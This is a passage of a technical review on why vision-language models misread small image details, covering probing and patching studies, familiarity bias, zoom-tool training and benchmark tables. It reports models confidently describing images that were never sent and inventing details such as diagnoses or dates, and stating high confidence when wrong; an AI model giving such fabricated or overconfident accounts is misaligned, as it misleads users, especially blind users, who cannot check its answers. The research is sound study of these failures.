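The theory fits the yogurt label less well. Letters, digits and colors are among the easiest things in an image to name, yet models still misread them when they are small. A shortage of names could explain why a model has trouble telling two odd shapes apart, or saying which of two nearly identical parts has a dent, but it can't explain why a model reads "12 JUN" as "18 JUN".

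### Looking at the right place

Attention weights, which set how much the language model draws on each visual token as it writes, provide another kind of internal evidence. *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, the study of automatic cropping, reported that attention falls on the right region even when the answer is wrong. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same in several model families. Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question, while deeper layers attended sparsely but reliably to the part of the image that held the evidence.

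Attention shows which tokens the model draws on but not what those tokens contain. In the fridge photo, a model could attend to the right token even if that token encoded only a ten-pixel smudge. Cropping can't show whether the original tokens held the detail, because it encodes the region again and can help even when those tokens were useless. Liu et al. used the deeper layers' attention to choose a mask that highlights the evidence regions, which raised the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training. They conclude that the models hold reliable evidence internally but underuse it. The result supports that conclusion best if the mask acts on tokens the model already has, as Mao and colleagues' method does. Masking the image itself would also give the encoder a less cluttered picture, which could account for some of the gain.

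*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how much the outputs of six models change when the image does, using three benchmarks. The models barely responded to the image on between 40% and 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. For these questions, a linear probe on each model's own encoder could tell altered images from the originals, yet the model's top answer changed only 2–11% of the time. The paper attributes this to a break between the encoder and the output. But detecting an altered image is much easier than reading the detail that a question asks about. A model should also keep its answer if the alteration doesn't affect the correct answer, so the low rate of change is not in itself a fault.

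### When training the language model does nothing

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report contrary results in *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*. They built four kinds of image that people can read: words hidden in the broad shapes of a landscape, distorted three-dimensional characters, characters made of colored dots, and Chinese characters fused into one another. Of 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, none scored above 2.5% on any set with one try. Even with 32 tries, no model scored above 5%, so bad luck alone does not explain the low scores.

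The researchers then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the sets. The table gives the percentage of test images the model read correctly on one try.

| Part trained | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Colored dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Projector | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

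With 32 tries, the version with a trained language model read 14% of the dot images and under 3% of the others. On ordinary tasks, such as reading book covers or solving geometry problems, training any of the parts reduced the error on the training examples by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder fails on their images.

Fu and colleagues found nearly the reverse: training the language model produced the largest gains. The difference in tasks explains much of the disagreement. In *Hidden in plain sight*, a simple rule applied to the encoder's vectors already gave good answers on several tasks, so the vectors contained information that the language model could learn to use. Gao and colleagues had no such evidence for their images. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions with the most influence on a network's output, and found that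 these regions were often outside the characters or covered only fragments of them. If the encoder's vectors don't distinguish the characters, training the parts of the model after the encoder can't recover them.

The failure of language-model training is thus better evidence than the success of encoder training. A retrained encoder might extract information it had missed, or it might rearrange information it already carried into a form the language model can use, such as the vectors it normally produces for printed letters. The fine-tuning results would look the same in either case. If a probe trained on the original encoder's vectors had succeeded, it would have shown that they already contained the information.

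Gao and colleagues found that shrinking pictures with hidden words helped most of the four models they tried, and helped more than blurring the pictures at full size. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models recognized hidden content when it occupied 6 or 10 consecutive visual tokens but not when it occupied 666, and attributes the failure to the mass of repeated background information at full size. Peng and colleagues' later results on hidden text fit this explanation for Gemini and Qwen, but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The same encoder can therefore produce readable vectors for a hidden word at one scale and fail at another. It can still represent letters, but leaves and rocks dominate its vectors at full size.

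Both positions are based on experiments with few models. Fu and colleagues ran their tuning experiments on models that used a 2023 language model and took small inputs, and Gao and colleagues tuned only one model. Neither group could repeat its experiment on a proprietary system.

### An answer inside the model that may do nothing

A probe or a logit lens can show that an answer is readable from a vector, but not that the model uses that vector to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers change the vector and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, for example, they copy a vector from one run of the model into the same position in another run.

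Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied both methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The questions came mainly from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. Zhang collected 200 wrong answers from each model and used the logit lens to read the middle layers. The correct answer was the top reading in at least one of those layers for 75% of LLaVA's errors, 91% of Qwen's and 69% of InternVL3's.

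Even at the best combination of layer and position, patching corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the correct answer in the middle layers is a by-product that has no effect on the final answer. The exception was one attention head in InternVL3, a small unit that moves information between positions. Patching it corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample, where random noise of the same size corrected 7.

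The reading and the patching both have problems. According to Zhang, the middle layers gave the correct "yes" for 95–100% of the errors in which the model said "no", but the correct "no" for fewer than 5% of the errors in which it said "yes". Layers that leaned toward "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce this pattern. The method also counts a success if any of 12 to 21 layers gives the right word, and with only two possible words, a reading that changes from layer to layer will often be right in at least one. The figures of 69–91% may therefore be weak evidence of what the models had seen.

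Zhang patched in vectors from donor pictures whose correct answer was the opposite one, so that a donor couldn't simply impose its own correct answer. This choice made a result near zero likely whether or not the replaced vector had any influence. For example, if a picture contains a dog and the model says "no", the donor was a picture for which "no" was right and the model had said so. A vector from that picture is unlikely to turn a "no" into a "yes". The reported counts are also inconsistent. Zhang reports no corrections in 12,600 patched runs on individual heads in Qwen, but the listed numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, and an appendix mentions one correction.

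In Zhang's other experiment, adding the middle-layer reading to LLaVA's final scores corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, which is consistent with a general lean toward "yes". Zhang doesn't claim that this improves overall accuracy, since applying the same remedy to every question brought no net gain.

Even apart from this experiment, a probe may recover details that the language model can't report. A probe may be given labeled examples, the target's exact location and a single fixed question, while the language model has to work out from the prompt what to look for and where. The information may also lie in a direction of the vector that the language model never learned to use. In Chandhok and colleagues' work on dog breeds, for example, a probe could learn the breeds from labels that hardly appeared in LLaVA's training. In such cases the detail is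 present, but the model can't report it without more training.

### How much of this applies to a few pixels?

Most evidence that models leave visual information unused comes from targets much larger than the yogurt date, such as circles, squiggles, faces and parts of animals. Fu and colleagues noted that some failures involved objects too small for the encoder to represent well, such as a dog's ear or a distant vehicle. The AllSpark Team's striped squares had nearly identical vectors by the end of Qwen3.8's encoder, so a language model would have little information for telling such fine patterns apart, however well its developers trained it.

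Yao and colleagues' screenshot training raised two Qwen models' scores on PerceptionBench while the encoder stayed frozen. This is the most direct evidence that the language model receives some smaller details but fails to use them, though part of the gain may come from choosing better crops rather than from reading the original vectors better.

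## What do models answer when they cannot make out a detail?

Vision-language models tend to give a definite answer even when they can't make out a detail. If the object is familiar, the answer is often whatever is usually true of such objects. Models give the usual answer even when the deciding detail is large, so researchers can study this behavior by altering something familiar and checking whether the model reports the altered version or the usual one.

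### Dogs with five legs

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on images with one altered element. Birds had a third leg, dogs had a fifth, the Adidas logo had an extra stripe, and flags had the wrong number of stars or stripes. People reviewed the images and rejected unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives the average accuracy of five leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

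| Altered subject | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% |
| Flags | 9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% |
| Optical illusions | 51% |
| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22% |

The models averaged 17% accuracy overall, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. They scored 51% on the illusion questions, which is no better than guessing because those questions were yes-or-no. Without the illusion questions, the average falls to 11%.

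As a control, the researchers asked about unaltered versions of the same subjects, and all five models scored 100%. This shows that the models recognized the subjects, but not that they could count, because a model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs. Better evidence comes from a linear probe trained on the output of vision encoders, which counted the legs correctly 95% of the time, so the encoders had detected the extra one. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the models' accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%, which suggests that recognizing the scene prompts the familiar answer.

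Rescaling the images to between 384 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side made only a marginal difference. But the models did worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (18%), and the researchers suspect this is because car logos take up less of the picture. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the questions were hard for them too.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of generated images, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of ears, wheels or other parts. Most of the numbers are small, which makes the task easier for people. People chose the right number from four options for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. With reasoning switched off, sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of their wrong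 answers on altered images, 77% gave the usual number.

The models gave the usual number of parts for 64–67% of images with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with a part added. When a leg is missing, nothing in the picture contradicts the expected count, and the same may be true when a detail is too small to register. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the expectation came from the picture. Warning the models that some images might be altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points.

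The effect varies with the subject of the image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 15% of counting questions about edited images correctly and gave the expected answer to 84.5%. On edited industrial images, it was right 85% of the time.

Vo and colleagues found similarly poor results with the newer GPT-5 and Grok 4. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models from that year, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, on a new set of altered scenes and misleading questions. They kept only the questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and the six models' average scores ranged from 18% to 31%. Because of that filter, the scores show that such failures are still easy to find, but not how common they are.

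### The blue banana

When a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow", it may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered it but answered from expectation. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tried to distinguish these explanations in ten open models, using 493 pictures of objects in the wrong color. They used the logit lens, which reads a model's middle layers as words, to compare the scores of the visible color and the usual one at every layer. Depending on the model, the visible color began to score higher, on average, between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers. At the last layer, it scored higher for 58% of pictures in the weakest model and 96% in the strongest.

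The researchers then compared the model's internal vectors for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", and probes could read the color from early layers almost equally well in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models encode the color but then override it, which they call an arbitration failure.

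One test of what drives the answer copied vectors from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60–84% of the answers from the visible color to the usual one. Replacing only those at the last position changed at most 1%. This may help explain why Zhang's patches, which changed one position at a time, corrected almost no errors. Visual evidence is spread over many image tokens, so a single replacement leaves most of it in place.

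The patching shows that the answer depends on the image tokens, but it doesn't show that visual evidence competes with the model's expectations. After the swap, the image tokens carry evidence of a yellow banana, so "yellow" is a reasonable answer. The researchers also found that the visible color's lead at the last layer predicts success, but this is close to true by definition because the last layer produces the answer. The probe results better support their conclusion.

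An object's overall color also covers a much larger area than a date label. If the encoder has blurred the label's characters together, the model may have little visual evidence to override. Even for colors, the decision was hard to correct. Adding a vector that pushed the early layers toward the visible color raised the accuracy of three models by only 1.4 to 3.8 points.

### Answers about pictures that don't exist

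In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in 20 categories about an accompanying picture, but sent models only the text. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

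Vision-language models have invented details such as license plates and plausible expiration dates when given no image at all. The invented details also tend to fit the kinds of pictures people ask about. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of missing medical image, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or said the image was missing.

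A model can also answer without using an attached image, which is harder to detect. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels a reply by comparing it with the model's reply to the same question without the image. The paper treats the label as a stand-in, because the reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. If the two replies match, the model may have ignored the image, or the image may have confirmed the obvious answer.

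### Why models seldom decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the reference answer. The best possible model that ignores images does worse on this measure than the best one that uses them, by

loss(ignoring the image) − loss(using it) = I(A; V | Q)

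The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A, given the question Q. Suppose the question is how many legs a dog has, and one dog in a thousand in the training photos has three while the rest have four. The image adds about 0.01 bits per question on average, so training barely penalizes a model that ignores the image. If the question is which of eight equally common colors a car has, the image adds 3 bits.

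Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training does not determine how the model should respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model fills in the image most likely to accompany the question and answers about that. This would explain both the four-legged answer and the invented diagnosis, but they assume it and do not test it directly.

As a remedy, they showed the model each training question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. They trained it to decline to answer in the last three cases. They did this with ten open models, after a separate stage that trained the projector to match questions with their images. The models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of the blank and wrong images before training and 3–18% afterwards. The errors on blank images disappeared, and most of the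 remaining errors involved a wrong image of the same kind. After training, the models also declined some questions they could have answered. For one model, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random starting point of the training run.

An unreadable label is a harder case than any of these. The photo shows the right tub, but the model can't read the characters on the label. None of the training examples taught the models to decline for that reason.

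Lan and colleagues tested whether frontier models would decline to answer when given that option. In 100 of their questions, such as one about the contents of a closed box, the image doesn't show enough to determine the answer, and the correct choice among four is "unknown".

| Model | Chose "unknown" |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% |
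| Gemini 3.5 | 11% |

Only Claude clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing. The screening with Gemini 3.5 Flash lowers all of these scores, and Gemini's most. But a user who asks about a label gives the model no list of options, so the model has to raise the possibility itself.

Confident guesses are riskiest for people who can't check them. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) examines photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. It shows examples that sighted people can identify but that models struggle with because of blur, rotation or poor framing.

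Some developers check photos separately before passing them to the model. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes a small classifier that labels each photo sharp or blurred, or uncertain when the classifier's confidence is below 60%. That could flag a shaky photo of the fridge. It wouldn't flag a sharp photo in which the date on the yogurt label becomes unreadable only after the model's software shrinks the image.

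### Checking a description fact by fact

Guesses are easy to miss in a long description because most of the other details are right. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, asked 25 models to describe 1,038 crowded images, including documents, app screens and charts, and checked the descriptions one fact at a time. The checks came from reference descriptions that three leading models wrote and criticized. The researchers dropped any image on which the three models could not agree, and people verified the rest. There are 10,718 checks, about ten per image. Roughly four in ten cover essential facts, and the rest cover details that models often get wrong.

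A language model marks each check. A description that misses any essential fact scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of error-prone details it gets right.

| Model | Essential facts right | Images with every essential fact right | Error-prone details right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6% | 78.9% | 78.0% | 61.6% |
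| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 78.2% | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% | 26.2% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Wei and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the reliability gap, and take it as a sign that models recognize fragments without consistently grasping the whole. In the stronger models, independent errors on individual facts would explain nearly all of the gap. If GPT-5.5 gets each fact right 93.2% of the time, its errors are independent, and an image has 3.9 essential facts on average, it should get all of them right for 0.932^3.9, or about 76%, of images. The actual figure is 78.2%, so the gap can be explained without a special failure of consistency. For someone who needs every line of an invoice to be correct, 78.2% is still the relevant figure.

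Small details fall mostly in the error-prone group, because facts had to be clearly visible and prominent to count as essential. The researchers built the error-prone group from mistakes models had made, which lowers the scores, much as PerceptionBench's construction did.

The scoring also does little to reward a model for saying it can't make out a detail. If a check requires a detail, the judge fails any description that omits it, so a model that calls a date illegible gets the same mark as one that invents a date. The people who verified the reference descriptions noticed that models tended to invent specific objects in shadowed or blurry areas. They deleted these inventions rather than replacing them with vague wording, so the references contain only what a person could make out.

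### What a stated confidence is worth

If a model doesn't decline to answer, a user might ask how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from that number which labels it read and which it guessed.

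Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small open models to name the dishes in 100 food photos, choosing from four options, then degraded the photos in six ways. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about chance, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%. That average stayed between 87% and 90% under every condition. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence figure.

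Ferdous also measured the probability that Qwen2-VL assigned to the words of its own answer, which is available for open models but often not for proprietary ones. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in most conditions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Several of these values rest on very few errors, such as the one mistake in 100 on the original photos. In severe low light, where the model made 78 mistakes, the AUROC was only 0.62.

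Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it wrote about the picture. When they replaced Qwen3-VL-4B's description of the image with a substantially different one and kept the rest of its reasoning, its confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases. They repeated the test on a version trained with the method from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which has the model rate its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning, so that fluent reasoning can't hide doubt about the image. That version's confidence hardly changed in 82–90% of cases. When Qwen3-VL-4B wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases.

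The image stayed in the input throughout these mathematics problems, so a model could have based its confidence on the image and been right to ignore a planted description. The results of the hesitation test are harder to justify, because there the doubt came from the model itself.

None of these studies varied the size of the detail being read. Ferdous shrank photos to 15% of their width and height and enlarged them again, but Qwen2-VL still named 92% of the dishes, because a dish fills most of its photo. For small details, the nearest evidence is Ge and colleagues' simulation, in which models fetched source pixels only when they gave their own answer a low probability. Most of the corrections from fetching source pixels remained under this restriction, so misreadings often had a low probability. But the simulation covered only questions the models had got wrong, so it doesn't measure how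 often they give correct readings an equally low probability.

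## Do zooming, code and longer reasoning repair the errors?

An oracle zoom corrects many misreadings, but it requires someone who already knows which region to enlarge. Many current models can choose a region and zoom in themselves, and some can also write code that measures an image or raises its contrast. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from 2025, were early examples. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images*, they could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning, without a separate vision model.

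### One zoom, step by step

Suppose a model with a crop tool receives the fridge photo and a question about when the yogurt expires.

1. The model reads the whole photo, shrunk if necessary to fit the pixel budget, along with the question and a short description of the tool.
2. It reasons in text, then writes either an answer or a tool call. The call gives the number of the image to crop and the coordinates of a box.
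3. Ordinary software cuts the box out of the stored photo, often enlarges it, and returns it as a new image.
4. The vision encoder turns the crop into visual tokens, which join everything already in the model's context.
5. The model continues reasoning and either answers or asks for another crop.

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes the format that Qwen3-VL uses. Coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 along each side, whatever the image's size, so in a photo of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels one unit is 4 pixels wide and 3 pixels tall. A box 60 units wide and 50 tall covers 240 × 150 pixels, which is enough for the date label and part of the tub. If the software enlarges that crop fourfold, the label is 160 pixels wide and spans five of Qwen3-VL's tokens, compared with about a third of a token in a first pass at 0.8 megapixels. The original photo is image 0 and each crop gets the next number, so the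 model can also crop a crop.

The weak point is the second step, placing the box, because the model has to rely on the first pass, in which the label may be only ten pixels wide. Ge and colleagues found that models' own boxes often missed the target when the image had been heavily shrunk.

Tools also differ in how many calls they allow. *ZoomLynx* (2026) gives its model three calls per question, and a call with invalid coordinates counts toward that limit. The model can also decline to answer, for instance because the evidence is insufficient or the target is absent.

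### Training a model to zoom

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom through reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt a task many times and makes its more successful attempts more likely. In each of 80 training steps, the model attempted 256 questions 16 times each, with up to six crops per attempt. Each attempt earned

reward = correct answer + correct format + zoom bonus

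and the model received the bonus only if its answer was right and it had zoomed at least once. The researchers gave it no examples of good zooming. Instead they chose the questions carefully, dropping those that the untrained model always or never got right. Among questions about small details, they kept only those it could answer when given the correct region.

For about the first 20 training steps, the model zoomed more and more, but in the wrong places. Then, until about step 45, it zoomed very often and its boxes improved. After that it zoomed less and kept its accuracy. Without the bonus for zooming, the model soon stopped zooming and scored 53% on HR-Bench's 4K images, against 75% with the bonus. When the bonus was also given for wrong answers, the model scored 72%.

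DeepEyes usually zoomed only about once per question on those images, which is too little when the target is hard to find. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training on harder questions. They built VisualProbe, a set of 4,000 training questions and 500 test questions about small targets among many look-alikes in large images. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 worked examples of multi-step searches, then used reinforcement learning.

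To save time, Lai and colleagues allowed at most six turns per attempt during this second stage. An attempt that ran out of turns would normally score zero, which teaches a model to answer early. They left such attempts out of the training update because it was unknown how they would have ended. In testing, the model could search for much longer than it had in training, and its accuracy kept rising as they raised the limit from 4 turns to 32. About 14% of its correct answers on the hardest questions took eight turns or more.

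Lai and colleagues tested all three models in the same way, averaging over repeated answers to each question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | VisualProbe, hard questions | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 23.9 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| DeepEyes | 35.1 | 83.3 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 48.0 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 |

DeepEyes gained 8 points on V\* in this comparison, but Zheng and colleagues reported a gain of 19, from 71.2% to 90.1%. Wei and colleagues measured a gain of 7, from 78.5% to 85.6%. The smaller gains are more credible because they come from two outside teams, each of which tested the starting and trained models under a single protocol.

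Mini-o3 also shows that a more detailed initial image leaves less room in the model's context for zoomed-in crops. With a budget of 2 megapixels per image, the model correctly answered 48% of the hard VisualProbe questions. With 12 megapixels it answered 36% correctly and almost never zoomed. A 12-megapixel image takes about 15,300 visual tokens at 28 × 28 pixels each, nearly half of the model's 32,000-token context. With half a megapixel the score was also 36%, which Lai and colleagues attribute to more misperceptions in the coarse image.

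### What does the tool add?

A model trained with a crop tool learns to use the tool, but it also practices on thousands of questions about small details. That practice could help even when the tool is switched off.

Cropping made a large difference only on 8K images in Zheng and colleagues' tests. When they trained the same model on the same questions without letting it crop, it scored 88.5% on V\*, against 90.1% with crops, and did equally well on 4K images. On 8K images, it scored 72.6% with crops and 60.8% without. Two of the three comparisons therefore don't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that looking again is essential for fine detail.

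Other researchers tested models without the tools they had trained with. Wei and colleagues found that without its tool, DeepEyes dropped from 85.6% to 81.2% on V\* and by 0.5 to 2.7 points on HR-Bench. Thyme, a model that edits images by writing code, scored half a point higher on V\* without its tools. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated the DeepEyes training from the released code. The retrained model scored 85.5% on V\* with the tool and 83.3% without it, a difference of four questions out of 191. On 4K images, it scored two points higher without the tool.

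Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed this through an entire training run. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier practice with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. The reward depended only on the final answer. They tested 21 checkpoints of each model on six sets of questions, with and without the tool, and split the improvement into two parts:

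gain with the tool available = gain without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

They then added up the size of each part over the whole run. The tool's part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares count increases and decreases alike, so they don't measure how much of the final gain came from the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

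As a control, Ma and colleagues ran the same training without the tool. On questions answered without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. Training had therefore improved how the models read the original image, and zooming during training added nothing to that improvement. Because the vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, the language model must have learned to make better use of the vectors it already received, which fits the evidence that models leave some visual information unused.

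The crop tool can also do harm. Before training, access to it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average score from 48% to 42%, though it raised Qwen3-VL's from 53% to 61%. The tool's instructions were distracting on their own, and when the two models saw them but could not use the tool, their scores fell by 6 and 13 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that training mainly removed this kind of harm, and that the models got little better at using a crop to answer the hardest questions.

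They then examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, with and without the tool. They labeled all 99 cases in which the model had zoomed and a random 100 of the 271 in which it hadn't. Scaling up the sample gives these approximate shares.

| What happened | Share of the 370 failures |
|---|---|
| The model didn't zoom and should have | 60% |
| It didn't zoom, and a zoom wasn't clearly needed | 13% |
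| It cropped the wrong region | 14% |
| It cropped the right region, which showed the answer, and still answered wrongly | 10% |
| It cropped the right region, but the target was still too small or unclear | 3% |

Most of these failures began before any crop reached the model. A better choice of when and where to zoom could address about three quarters of them, but nobody tested whether the model would have correctly read the crops it never received.

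### Was each look needed, and did the model use it?

Overall accuracy can't show whether a particular crop helped. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, stopped models just before each crop and compared three ways of continuing. The model answered at once, or received the crop it had asked for, or received random crops of the same size. Each time, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They computed two differences:

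needed = probability with the real crop − probability with no crop

used = probability with the real crop − average probability with random crops

Suppose the model gives "12 JUN" a probability of 0.50 before zooming, 0.90 after seeing the label, and 0.55 after seeing a random piece of shelf. The crop was needed, because it raised the probability by 0.40, and it was used, because it raised the probability 0.35 higher than the random piece did. If the piece of shelf had also raised the probability to 0.90, the second number would be zero, and the improvement would have had nothing to do with the label. A crop passes if both numbers exceed a small threshold. Peng and colleagues call crops that fail spurious.

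On V\* and both sets of HR-Bench images, 47% to 84% of the crops made by published zooming models were spurious. In the model Peng and colleagues started from, only 10–12% of crops were both needed and used. About two thirds of the reward for correct answers went to crops that were neither needed nor used.

The test probably undercounts useful crops in long searches. A crop of an empty shelf helps the model by ruling out that spot, but the test counts it as spurious because it does little to raise the probability of the right answer immediately. The problem is limited here because most of the questions needed only one or two crops.

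Peng and colleagues then changed the reward. A crop that passed both tests earned a bonus, and any other crop brought a penalty of 0.05. With at most six crops, the penalties could never push the reward for a right answer below that for a wrong one. This version reached 89.5% on V\*, 80.2% on HR-Bench's 4K images and 76.4% on its 8K images, 6 to 9 points higher than the version trained with rewards only for correct answers. It made about as many crops as that version, 1.78 per question against 1.84, and about a third of its crops were still spurious. Some of the gain may again come from a better first look at the image.

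A model can need a crop that a person wouldn't. *$R^2$* (2026) calls a crop redundant if a careful reader could already see the decisive detail in the original image. By that standard, a crop of Ge and colleagues' purple bag might be redundant, even though their model couldn't name the color until they enlarged it.

### Zooming in training, not in use

If practice improves a model's first look at an image, a developer could use zooming to make the practice questions and then do without the tool. Wei and colleagues take this approach in a method they call region-to-image distillation, which trains a model on synthetic questions about close-up crops. They kept a question only if strong models that saw the crop largely agreed on the answer. They drew a box around the region on the full image during training but not during testing.

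Training worked better when the stronger model wrote the questions from a close-up view rather than the full image. With 10,000 training examples, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ZoomBench rose from 38% to 53% with close-up questions, but only to 41% with full-image questions. Leaving out the drawn box lowered the score from 53% to 46%.

After training on all 74,000 examples, the distilled model averaged 81.9% on four tests of detail in large images. Before this training, it averaged 76.5%, or 79.1% with its official crop tool. The best of the seven zooming models in the comparison, which has 30 billion parameters, averaged 80.5%. The distilled model was also about ten times faster than the zooming models because it encoded each image once.

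This approach can't restore pixels that the model never receives. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that zooming can therefore still add information when software has shrunk the image first. The method also improved counting only slightly. On CountQA, a test of counting in everyday photos, the trained model's score rose from 29% to 32%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 67%.

### More inspection, similar scores

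Leading models can often run code as well as crop images. They have both tools on VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of scientific images, where Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score of 64%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. A model can therefore reach about the same accuracy with far less inspection. But these are different models, and Sonnet might have done worse with fewer calls.

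One question asks for the approximate weight of a protein that appears as a faint numbered spot on a gel image. Reading the spot's height against a scale gives the correct range, 40–50 kilodaltons. The image is 412 × 409 pixels, so it fits easily within these models' limits, and enlarging it adds no information.

- GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold, looked once more and answered correctly in six turns.
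- Claude Sonnet 5.5 cropped the spot, measured the scale, raised the contrast and calculated a weight of about 48.7. It was also right, after 18 turns.
- Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and 20 views of the image, with grids and reference lines, and answered 50–70. It seems to have measured the printed number "22" beside the spot instead of the spot itself.

Grok's measurements didn't help because it measured the wrong thing. More turns gave it more chances to detect the mistake, but it repeated the mistake in each new view.

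The cost per question ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth of what Claude Opus 5.5 cost for a score of 61%.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

Cropping works best when one small region holds the answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 95.7% on V\*, where most questions are of that kind, according to Zheng and colleagues. But it scored only 40.8% on O3-bench, introduced in *InSight-o3*, where questions require a model to combine details from separate parts of a dense chart or map. Those questions also need more reasoning, so vision errors alone don't explain the gap.

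Counting is hard even with the right crop. When Wei and colleagues gave eight models the correct region, the models averaged 56% on counting questions and between 72% and 80% on every other type. An enlarged crop makes the objects clearer, but the model still has to find each one and avoid counting any twice.

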